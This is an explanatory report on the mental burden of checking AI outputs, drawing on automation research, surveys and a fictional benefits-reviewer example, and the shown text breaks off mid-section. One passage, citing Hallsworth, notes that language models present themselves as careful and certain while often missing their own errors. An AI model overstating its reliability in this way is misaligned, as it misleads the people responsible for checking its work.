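# Workers Who Check AI Outputs: Mental Burden, Time, Authority and Metrics

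## What it means to check an AI system's work

Many organisations have an AI system draft work, such as a reply to a patient, a decision on a claim or computer code, and assign a worker to catch its mistakes. That worker is the *human in the loop*, a person who must review, approve, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. A supervisor who reads a monthly summary of a chatbot's conversations with customers is outside the loop in this sense, because the customers have already received its answers.

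Companies use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach takes three radically different forms in practice, with different consequences for performance and for the skills people develop. Customers who hear that a company keeps a human in the loop therefore learn little unless the company also explains what that person does.

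Most of what the human does is *verification*, which means finding out whether an AI output is correct and fit for its purpose. For example, a reply to a patient may get every medical fact right but still be useless because it answers a question the patient did not ask. Verification uses up the worker's time, mental effort and motivation, and this *verification burden* usually comes on top of existing duties.

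### How verification differs from producing, proofreading and auditing

The main practical difference between producing work and verifying it is that a worker can skip the verification without leaving a trace. To write a decision on a benefit claim, an officer has to open the file, find the claimant's income and apply the rule. If the officer instead receives a finished letter, they can approve it without opening the file, and the approved letter will look the same as if they had checked it.

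Verifying an output also requires an independent basis for judging what is right, whether a source document, a rule or the checker's own expertise. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), the summary report of an MIT working group on generative AI, gives the example of Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug maker that uses AI to draft parts of its applications for regulatory approval. An experienced employee can validate and adjust such a draft, but a novice cannot and would do better to rely on human experts.

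Depending on the output, checking can take much less effort than doing the work from scratch, or almost as much. A worker can check a quotation against its source in seconds. To check that a summary of a long file left out nothing important, the worker has to read the file, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

Proofreading is narrower than checking. A proofreader compares a text with the rules of the language and with itself, and so catches a misspelt name or a total that does not match its parts, but not a wrong income figure in a well-written sentence. Clumsy prose used to be a fair hint of careless work, but language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so the quality of the prose is no longer much of a guide.

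An audit happens after the outputs have taken effect. Auditors who work by hand usually look at a sample, though Armstrong and Shah note that AI tools now let auditors search a whole set of records for anomalies. An audit can reveal a pattern of errors and lead to repayment or a change of procedure, but it cannot stop the wrong letter from reaching the claimant.

### Three jobs

Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, tried two AI tools to help its clinicians with paperwork. Patients had begun sending far more online messages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors and nurses were answering them and finishing their records after hours, during what they call "pajama time". The first tool, built into the electronic medical record, drafts a reply to the patient's message for the clinician to edit. The second turns a recording of a visit into a medical note for the doctor to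 review.

A doctor who reviews a visit note was in the room and can compare the note with memory, but one who reviews a drafted reply may have to go back to the record to find out whether the advice suits the patient. Before the hospital adopted the note-taking tool, it sent recordings to medical professionals abroad, and the doctor reviewed their notes for accuracy too.

The second job is at an insurance firm that Armstrong and Shah call Epsilon, whose field agents assess the risk of insuring valuable property. The agents train extensively and work from long manuals. Epsilon plans to have an AI tool search the manuals and other data and compile the relevant information, which the agent would then review for accuracy and relevance. A caseworker who asks a chatbot which rule covers a family's circumstances is in much the same position. In both jobs, the person sees what the tool found, but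 the error may be that it missed something.

Programming is the third, and software development was the most common use of generative AI among the companies in the MIT study. The tool drafts code from a request in ordinary language, and a programmer reviews it. Programmers have an advantage over clinicians because they can run the code and see what happens. That advantage shrinks if the same tool also writes the tests, since both the code and the tests can reflect the same misunderstanding of the request. It shrinks further when the reviewer is not a programmer. At a manufacturer that Armstrong and Shah call Phi, a mechanical engineer with little programming skill used an AI tool to write code for the electronics of prototypes. Such an engineer can see whether the prototype moves as intended, but would have difficulty finding a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

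### Levels of control

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, which can work in places where divers would risk their lives. Under *supervisory control*, a computer decides and acts by itself for short periods and within limits, while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in to direct or reprogram it.

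This work produced a scale of ten levels, from full human control to full automation. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) credits Sheridan and Verplank with the first such scale. The levels, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in 2000, are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
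| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

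A human in the loop works at level 5, or at level 4 where the person also carries out the decision. At level 6 the system acts unless the reviewer objects in time, so a reviewer who falls behind approves by default. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all, and can only audit it. These levels describe how a process is formally designed, and actual practice may differ. If a reviewer approves every draft without reading it, the process is still at level 5 on paper, but the same errors reach the public as would at level 7.

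*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the scale because a single line from human to computer forces a trade-off that need not exist. It proposes two separate dimensions, so that a design can aim for both high automation and high human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had earlier refined the scale by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages matter for checking because a person can control the final decision while relying on automation for the earlier steps. The Epsilon agent keeps full control of the final assessment, but the tool does most of the acquiring and analysing. A single level number would hide the agent's reliance on material the tool selected.

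### Bainbridge's ironies

Assigning a person to check a system's work does not mean they will do it well. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people might do this job badly. She began with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator's two main duties are then to monitor the automatic system and to take over (or call someone more experienced) when it fails.

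Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Having operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since they can copy down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. She also expected operators to monitor a system poorly after it had performed acceptably for a long time. This is close to what researchers call *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system less than its actual reliability warrants.

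The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what standard the operator could use to judge that.

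Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent a long period watching may therefore have become an inexperienced one by the time they have to take over, when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had learned to run them by hand, which later operators would not have. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

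The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and some of it applies to office work better than the rest. The half-hour limit does not transfer directly, because a plant operator watches a continuous process in which nothing may happen for hours, while a person reviewing drafts has to make a decision about each one and can usually pause to look something up. The impossible task is also less general than it sounds. A clerk who could never have searched ten thousand files can still confirm that one figure matches one document, but the difficulty returns when the output is a judgement beyond the checker's own competence.

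The loss of practice, however, seems to apply almost unchanged, because a caseworker who no longer writes decisions stops rehearsing the rules needed to recognise a wrong one. A smaller observation in the same paper also seems to apply. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which computer assistance worsened overall performance because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer was extra work.

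### From doing tasks to supervising them

Pilots and utility operators have supervised automated systems for decades, and generative AI has now brought this kind of work to professions where it is relatively new, such as law and medicine. Across the applications they studied, Armstrong and Shah found that the worker's role "shifted away from executing a task and toward supervising a task". They compare the worker to a machinist who once operated a mill by hand and now oversees one that runs a computer program. The companies mostly deployed AI with a human in the loop, and the researchers did not see significant layoffs.

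The quality of these jobs varies widely. Operators in nuclear power have interesting, well-paid and intense work, while people who tend automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range with generative AI, from tedious review of generated content to skilled interpretation and troubleshooting.

The working group gathered its evidence between 2023 and 2025. It conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and manufacturing, held meetings with representatives of more than 50 organisations, and compared the results with a large survey of workers from late 2023. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, lists executives, managers and employees among the interviewees. But Armstrong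 and Shah caution that the interviewees were often managers rather than the frontline staff whose jobs had changed, and that the firms were mainly large and long established. Some of the applications were still plans when the interviews began, and some of the findings concern jobs that companies would need if their plans succeeded. The study is therefore good evidence of how large employers are redesigning work, but much weaker evidence of how well workers check AI outputs. It gives no figures for the errors that the new supervisors catch, although Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers introduce random errors to test their staff's vigilance.

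Surveys of AI use don't show how many people check AI outputs as part of their job, but they give a rough upper limit. The polling company Gallup found that, as of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their role daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults that summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month, which fits between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures. Such surveys can include someone who only asks a chatbot for an office party recipe, which doesn't involve supervising AI, and can miss a worker who checks the output of an employer's system but doesn't think of that as using AI.

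In November, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. This could be because some of the effort moved from drafting to checking, or because drafting was never very demanding. The survey answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

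### An example: the benefits reviewer

In a fictional example, a public agency uses an AI system to draft decisions on welfare benefit claims. Each draft grants or refuses the claim, sets the amount and gives reasons. A benefits reviewer must approve, change or reject the draft before the agency sends a decision to the claimant.

The reviewer receives 200 drafts a day. Ten of them (5%) are wrong, for example because the system misread a payslip or applied last year's income limit. A full check takes four minutes. The reviewer opens the claim file, compares the facts in the draft with the documents, applies the rule and reads the letter as the claimant will. The reviewer's existing duties, answering claimants' calls and handling appeals, leave 150 minutes a day for checking. The ten wrong drafts are as well written as the other 190, and nothing on the screen identifies them.

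## The mental cost of checking

A full check takes the benefits reviewer four minutes, but the verification burden also includes the mental effort and motivation the check requires. Feigh (2026), an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision support, analyzes these demands separately in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*. Feigh compares the checker to the supervisor of a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, gives few clues about where to look and bears no responsibility for the consequences.

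Feigh describes the burden as the strain of trying to regain authority over work that a person has partly handed over but is still responsible for. She traces discussion of the problem to the cognitive engineer David Woods, who wrote in 1985 about automated systems that in practice make the decision while a human remains responsible for it.

Checking is hard partly because the reviewer reads the text instead of writing it. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced better than what they only read. An officer who has just written a decision knows where each figure came from, but a reviewer has to work that out. People also tend to believe text that is easy to read, which makes errors harder to notice when every draft reads well.

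### Checking one letter

Suppose one of the day's drafts grants a claimant a monthly benefit and a heating supplement. Only households with an income below $1,250 a month qualify for the supplement. The file contains two payslips for $600 each, and the draft gives the claimant's monthly income as $1,200.

The reviewer does not know whether the letter contains an error, or where or what it might be. The income matches the payslips, the limit is current and the sums are right. The reviewer could approve the letter now or look into whether the payslips are recent or whether a partner also has earnings. Someone who writes a letter generally knows when it is done, because all the required parts are there. Feigh points out that it is less obvious when to stop checking. If the reviewer has found nothing, the letter may be correct, or there may be an error somewhere they have not looked.

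This letter does contain an error. The employer pays every two weeks, so the claimant has 26 paydays a year and a monthly income of $600 × 26 / 12 = $1,300. A reviewer will see this in seconds if they think to look at the pay period. Otherwise, they may add up the same two payslips and confirm the wrong figure. Feigh notes that the burden is greater when AI helps people produce work they cannot evaluate. In one study she cites, showing people the AI system's reasoning helped them catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Rare errors are also harder to spot, because people who seldom find errors stop expecting them.

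Finding the error creates more work. At $1,300 the household is over the limit, so the reviewer has to remove the supplement, recalculate the benefit and rewrite the reasons. Part of the claim is now refused, so the reviewer also has to explain in the letter how to appeal. Then they must read it all again in case the changes introduced new mistakes. They could ask the system for a corrected draft, but they would have to check that too. According to research that Feigh cites, the more work a mistake takes to fix, the less likely people are to fix it. A reviewer at the end of a long day might correct the income and leave the supplement in.

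A document's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) discusses this problem in scientific research. A short answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may need little time to check a long summary of familiar material. The paper uses the term "verification debt" for checking that is still outstanding when people start to rely on an output. If the reviewer approves the $1,200 and next year's renewal starts from that figure, someone will eventually have to correct both decisions.

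Writing produces visible progress, but checking may only establish that nothing was wrong. Feigh calls this the motivational part of the burden. A reviewer who spends four minutes checking a correct draft has no more to show for it than if they had approved it unread. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error will find one wrong draft in every 20 on average, or one for every 80 minutes of checking.

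### Workload, alert fatigue and workslop

The verification burden is only one part of a person's workload. The benefits reviewer also handles phone calls and appeals, which involve no AI output. Halving the calls would give the reviewer more time, but each draft would be as hard to check as before. Linking every figure in a draft to its source document would make each check easier, even if the number of drafts and calls stayed the same.

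People develop *alert fatigue* when they receive so many warnings that they stop responding to them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) gives the example of medical staff who become less responsive to critical notifications because so many others are redundant. The benefits reviewer gets no warnings. The agency could add automatic ones to make the search easier, but if most were false alarms, the reviewer would develop alert fatigue too.

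*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks finished but has too little substance to be useful, and that someone passes on to a colleague anyway. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* covers a survey of 1,150 workers by Stanford University researchers and a consulting firm. Respondents who received workslop thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability. Checking is a burden even when an AI draft is excellent, but with workslop the recipient has to do the checking that the sender skipped.

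Skipping checks seems to be common. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure would include people who did so only occasionally, so it does not mean that two thirds of outputs go unchecked. They also mention the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which apologised after an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors.

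*'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes what happens inside organisations, based partly on a panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand. An employee who is good at prompting can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about. An expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. In the past the creator did about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer 20%, but Tate and Yang say these shares have now reversed. The percentages are rough impressions, but the reason for the shift is clear enough. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing a draft without a matching reduction in the work of checking it.

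Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang also found burnout and high turnover among experts in the organisations they spoke with. If these experts leave, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI content more and approve it faster, which would shorten the queue but make the checking worse.

### Too much stimulus and too little

The reviewers whom Tate and Yang describe have too much to check. A checker can also have too little to do. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, contrasts verification burdens, caused by too much stimulus, with "vigilance atrophy", caused by too little. (He uses "burden" more narrowly than Feigh, whose motivational cost would fall largely under his second heading.)

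In the first case, the worker has a lot of material that may well be valuable, but cannot inspect the reasoning behind it. Hallsworth thinks language models make this worse because they convincingly describe themselves as careful and certain, even though they are often bad at detecting their own errors. A worker may relax because the system seems to be checking its own work. After discovering that it isn't, the same worker may distrust everything it produces and become exhausted trying to work out what it did.

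For the second case, Hallsworth imagines a radiologist who signs off on scans that an AI system has already read, and a compliance officer who waves through most of the transactions that a model has sorted. Little in these jobs holds the worker's attention. He also worries, more speculatively, that professionals who resent the system for taking over the interesting part of their work might start rejecting its outputs out of boredom or ill will, even when the outputs are correct.

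To reduce overload, Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises at once, designing screens that guide the person through an evaluation, and setting aside working time when they don't have to oversee AI. To counter underload, he suggests letting people practise the tasks that AI has taken over, strengthening mentoring and professional networks, and finding ways to make the job meaningful again.

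A fix for one problem can make the other worse. A reviewer with a pile of complicated self-employment claims would benefit from fewer drafts and a fixed sequence of checks. Someone who has spent the afternoon approving simple renewals is already paying little attention, and a fixed sequence would give them more boxes to tick without thinking. Deciding a few claims from scratch might help this reviewer concentrate, but the first reviewer has no time to do that. As Hallsworth notes, both problems can affect the same person on the same day, and people who are too exhausted to catch errors may also stop caring whether they catch them.

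His essay is an argument about where these jobs are heading, and several of his examples are predictions. However, there are many older experiments on the effects of too little stimulus.

### Why monitoring is tiring

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, the share of double jumps they detected fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Later experiments have mostly found a similar steep early fall, followed by a slower decline or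 a plateau. This fall in the detection of rare signals over a period of monitoring is called the *vigilance decrement*.

People may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or because they have become more cautious and want stronger evidence before they report anything. Researchers can separate the two by counting false alarms. An observer who reports fewer real double jumps and fewer imaginary ones may only have become more cautious. If false alarms do not fall, a loss of sensitivity is the more likely explanation.

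Hemmerich and colleagues describe a recent study that linked the decrement to both changes and to lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method found that only caution and lapses robustly predicted it. If this also holds for people who check AI outputs, part of the decline over a shift is a growing reluctance to object, which a rest break might do little to reduce.

Researchers disagree about what causes the decrement. Underload theorists think monitoring is so monotonous that the mind wanders. Overload theorists think it uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replenish them. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites evidence for overload, including an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when the task required people to hold spatial information in memory. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories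 and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early underload theories could not explain why people find monitoring effortful, tiring and stressful, but later theories about mind-wandering can.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed several kinds of evidence and sided with the overload theorists. They began with experiments that compare simultaneous and successive tasks. In a simultaneous task, the observer can see everything they need at once, such as two lines that may differ in length. In a successive task, the observer must compare what they see with a standard they remember. The results supported the idea that vigilance draws on limited attentional resources. By analogy, a reviewer who can see the payslip beside the draft has an easier job than one who has to remember it.

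Warm and colleagues also looked at studies in which researchers used ultrasound to track blood flow in the brain during vigilance tasks and found changes linked to the fall in performance. In other studies, physiological measurements and self-reports both showed that vigilance tasks made people less engaged and more distressed, with larger effects for harder tasks. People also rated the mental workload of these apparently undemanding tasks as high.

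A common way to obtain such ratings is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. A person rates a task on six subscales, usually from 0 to 100. In the standard version they then go through all 15 possible pairs of subscales and choose, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a subscale is its weight. After an hour of checking drafts, the benefits reviewer might answer like this:

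| Subscale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task required | 80 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace was | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | How stressed, irritated or discouraged they felt | 60 | 2 |
| Performance | How well they think they did (a high rating means badly) | 40 | 1 |
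| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task required | 10 | 0 |

The weighted ratings add up to 1,050, and dividing by 15 gives a workload score of 70. The subscales show where the load comes from, which here is mainly thinking and time pressure. The score is still a personal judgement, and one person may give a 70 to the same workload that another gives a 50. It is therefore most useful for comparing two tasks that the same people have done, such as writing letters and checking them.

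Warm and colleagues found that a task with very little stimulation can still be hard mental work, which complicates Hallsworth's contrast. A reviewer whose afternoon of renewals looks easy may need rest as well as something more interesting to do.

Mackworth's curve, like Bainbridge's half-hour limit, does not apply directly to reviewing drafts. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance from sustained attention, which requires active processing throughout, like driving through a city at rush hour. Reading benefit decisions is closer to sustained attention, even though the errors are rare.

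### What workers report

In March 2026 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave the overload problem a popular name, "brain fry". In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers, all at large companies, according to BCG's notice of the study. They asked the workers whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools excessively, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios reported in *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* that 14% of those who used AI said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog, with headaches and slower decisions.

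Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that in the same survey, workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put 14% more mental effort into their work. They also had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. (The 14% increase in effort is separate from the 14% of workers who had experienced brain fry.) Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

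Workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks reported less burnout. Bedard and colleagues treat burnout as emotional exhaustion and distinguish it from brain fry, which is acute mental fatigue. Handing over a dull task entirely seems to affect workers quite differently from handing it over and then having to check the result.

A survey like this can show that some workers recognise the experience and that those with more oversight tend to report more strain, but not that oversight caused the strain, because employers may give the most oversight to people whose jobs were already demanding. Respondents were asked whether they had *ever* felt this way, so the 14% could include someone who had one bad afternoon. They also had to decide for themselves whether AI or the rest of a long day had tired them out, and there was no comparable figure for fatigue from email or meetings. The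 percentages for effort and fatigue are differences in what people reported, and they don't measure how many errors tired checkers missed. BCG also sells advice on how to introduce AI, and Bedard's recommendation that companies redesign jobs around AI would create work for consultants. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but they would carry more weight if researchers without such an interest found the same.

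Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, led by researchers at the University of California at Berkeley. They concluded that AI intensified work, with employees processing more information and separating work less from the rest of their lives. The study could detect changes that a single survey would miss, but it covered only one company.

Interviews give a better idea of where the effort goes. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company about a year after it began introducing AI tools. Seven of the ten software engineers and one of the three architects described a heavier cognitive load, but none of the three testers or five senior managers did. One engineer said AI had made the work harder, partly because being able to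 do more created pressure to do more, and partly because the engineer was accountable for the code and had to read it line by line. Another said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible for what the AI produced.

Some of the same people also found AI helpful. The engineer who read code line by line said that AI reduced the workload by summarising large files. A colleague who used it to plan an unfamiliar task said, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong." A test engineer enjoyed working with AI because it found gaps in the tests. In that case the AI was checking the person's work, which may be why it helped.

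The company makes software for public health, government and taxation, where mistakes have serious consequences, so its engineers probably check more carefully than most. The interviewees were volunteers, and Alami and colleagues counted anyone who mentioned a burden at least once. Their figures show how common the complaint was among these engineers, but not how heavy the burden was.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results from a larger and more varied group. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each example, participants compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. The table shows their answers, excluding activities they considered irrelevant to the task.

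| Activity | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Most participants felt that AI made their work easier, and even evaluation took less effort in just over half of the examples. But AI helped least often with evaluation, and participants were at least three times as likely to report extra effort for it as for any other activity. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws complained that it made things up to agree with the argument and that checking took valuable time.

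The survey's respondents were mostly people who had chosen to use AI for their own tasks, and they probably tended to choose tasks where it helps. A benefits reviewer can't choose which drafts arrive, and checks them for an agency that has already decided to use the system. This may explain part of the gap between the engineers' complaints and the survey's more positive answers. The survey also asked about effort for a whole task, so a worker who saved an hour of writing and spent ten minutes checking could reasonably report that the job had become easier.

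Participants' ratings of the effort of evaluation also varied with their confidence. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with a rating 0.23 points lower on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). Each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with a rating 0.10 points higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well engage more closely with the AI's answer. If so, the people best able to check the answer may also find checking it the most work.

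Lower effort is a benefit only if workers still check the output. Participants reported having thought critically in about 59% of the examples, and 44 of the 319 mentioned a lack of time as an obstacle. One was a sales representative who risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota. They used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused using less effort overall with needing less effort to think critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. Some participants who found evaluation easier may have been doing less of it.

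## Complacency, automation bias and overreliance

A reviewer who approves a wrong draft may never have looked at the evidence, or may have looked at it and believed the draft anyway. Automation researchers have separate terms for these failures.

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It concerns where people look and how often. *Automation bias* means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence justifies, so it concerns how people interpret the evidence they have. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong AI outputs, whatever the cause. The opposite, rejecting correct outputs, is *underreliance*.

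The letter with the heating supplement, which understated the income of a claimant paid every two weeks, illustrates the differences between these terms. Suppose a reviewer has time to open the payslips but doesn't, because the system is usually right about income. Skipping them is complacency if income errors are common enough to justify checking, and it leads to overreliance here because the draft is wrong. Another reviewer opens the payslips, notices the two-week pay period and decides that the system must have allowed for it. This reviewer monitored the system properly but gave too much weight to the system's figure, which is automation bias.

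Complacency can go unnoticed for a long time because most of the drafts a complacent reviewer approves are correct. Overreliance can also occur without complacency or bias. If a claimant's partner has earnings that appear nowhere in the file, a reviewer who reads every document and weighs it sensibly will still accept a wrong decision.

Trust is also distinct from reliance, because it is an attitude rather than a behavior. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*, surveyed 294 students at a Chinese university. The belief most consistently linked to less checking was that further checking is unnecessary, for example because the code has passed its tests. The number of different activities students handed to AI was unrelated to how much they said they checked.

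### Omission and commission errors

In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a pharmacist might dispense a dangerous combination of drugs because one of them is new and the software that should flag the combination has no entry for it. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the software might propose an adult dose for a child, and the pharmacist might dispense it even though the date of birth is on the prescription.

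People who check finished drafts mostly risk commission errors, because each draft is a recommendation, but they also risk omission errors when a draft leaves something out. For example, a doctor who reads an AI summary that doesn't mention an allergy may assume the patient has none.

A commission error can result from either complacency or automation bias. For example, a pharmacist who follows wrong advice from software may not have looked at the patient's date of birth, or may have seen it and assumed the software had taken it into account. Counting commission errors therefore doesn't show which of the two caused them.

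### Monitoring with other work to do

The first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the routine missed during four 30-minute sessions.

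Reliability in this experiment meant the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. Unpredictable automation apparently kept people checking. An AI system with steady quality may likewise get less scrutiny than one whose quality noticeably varies.

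Complacency appeared when people had to steer and manage fuel while monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth's observers showed when their only task was watching a clock.

Many people who check AI outputs are in the busier condition, including the benefits reviewer, who also handles calls and appeals. The comparison isn't exact, because a pilot's tasks compete for attention from second to second, whereas a reviewer can usually finish a call before opening the next draft. But calls still leave less time for drafts, and a reviewer who is thinking about a difficult appeal may read the next draft less closely.

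### People with and without an aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with changing reliability among people who all had automation, so their comparison could not show how well people would have done without it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without automation in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method and results in detail.

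Eighty students completed eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

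| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the map or gauge that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

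Overall, however, students did better with the aid. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about six fewer where it failed. Students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct events, and a machine that followed the aid's every instruction would have got 88, so the person in the loop added almost nothing to the total score. The students caught some of the aid's failures but also made mistakes on about five events that it had handled correctly.

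These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a similar pattern in research on diagnostic aids, where people depend more on more reliable aids but still less than the aids' reliability warrants. A person can therefore trust a system too little in general and still accept its wrong outputs.

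Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But students with the aid found the task as difficult as students without it did, and said they put in as much effort. If this also holds for office work, an employer can't detect complacency by asking workers whether they are trying hard.

The students took part for course credit and no real aircraft was at risk, so the percentages may not apply to professionals. The aid's 12% failure rate is also higher than the benefits system's 5%. Still, students were much more likely to miss the same events when they expected an aid to announce them.

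### Trainees who saw the aid fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an automated aid can fail with letting them see it fail. The participants were engineering students who operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them also experienced two faults during training that the aid did not detect.

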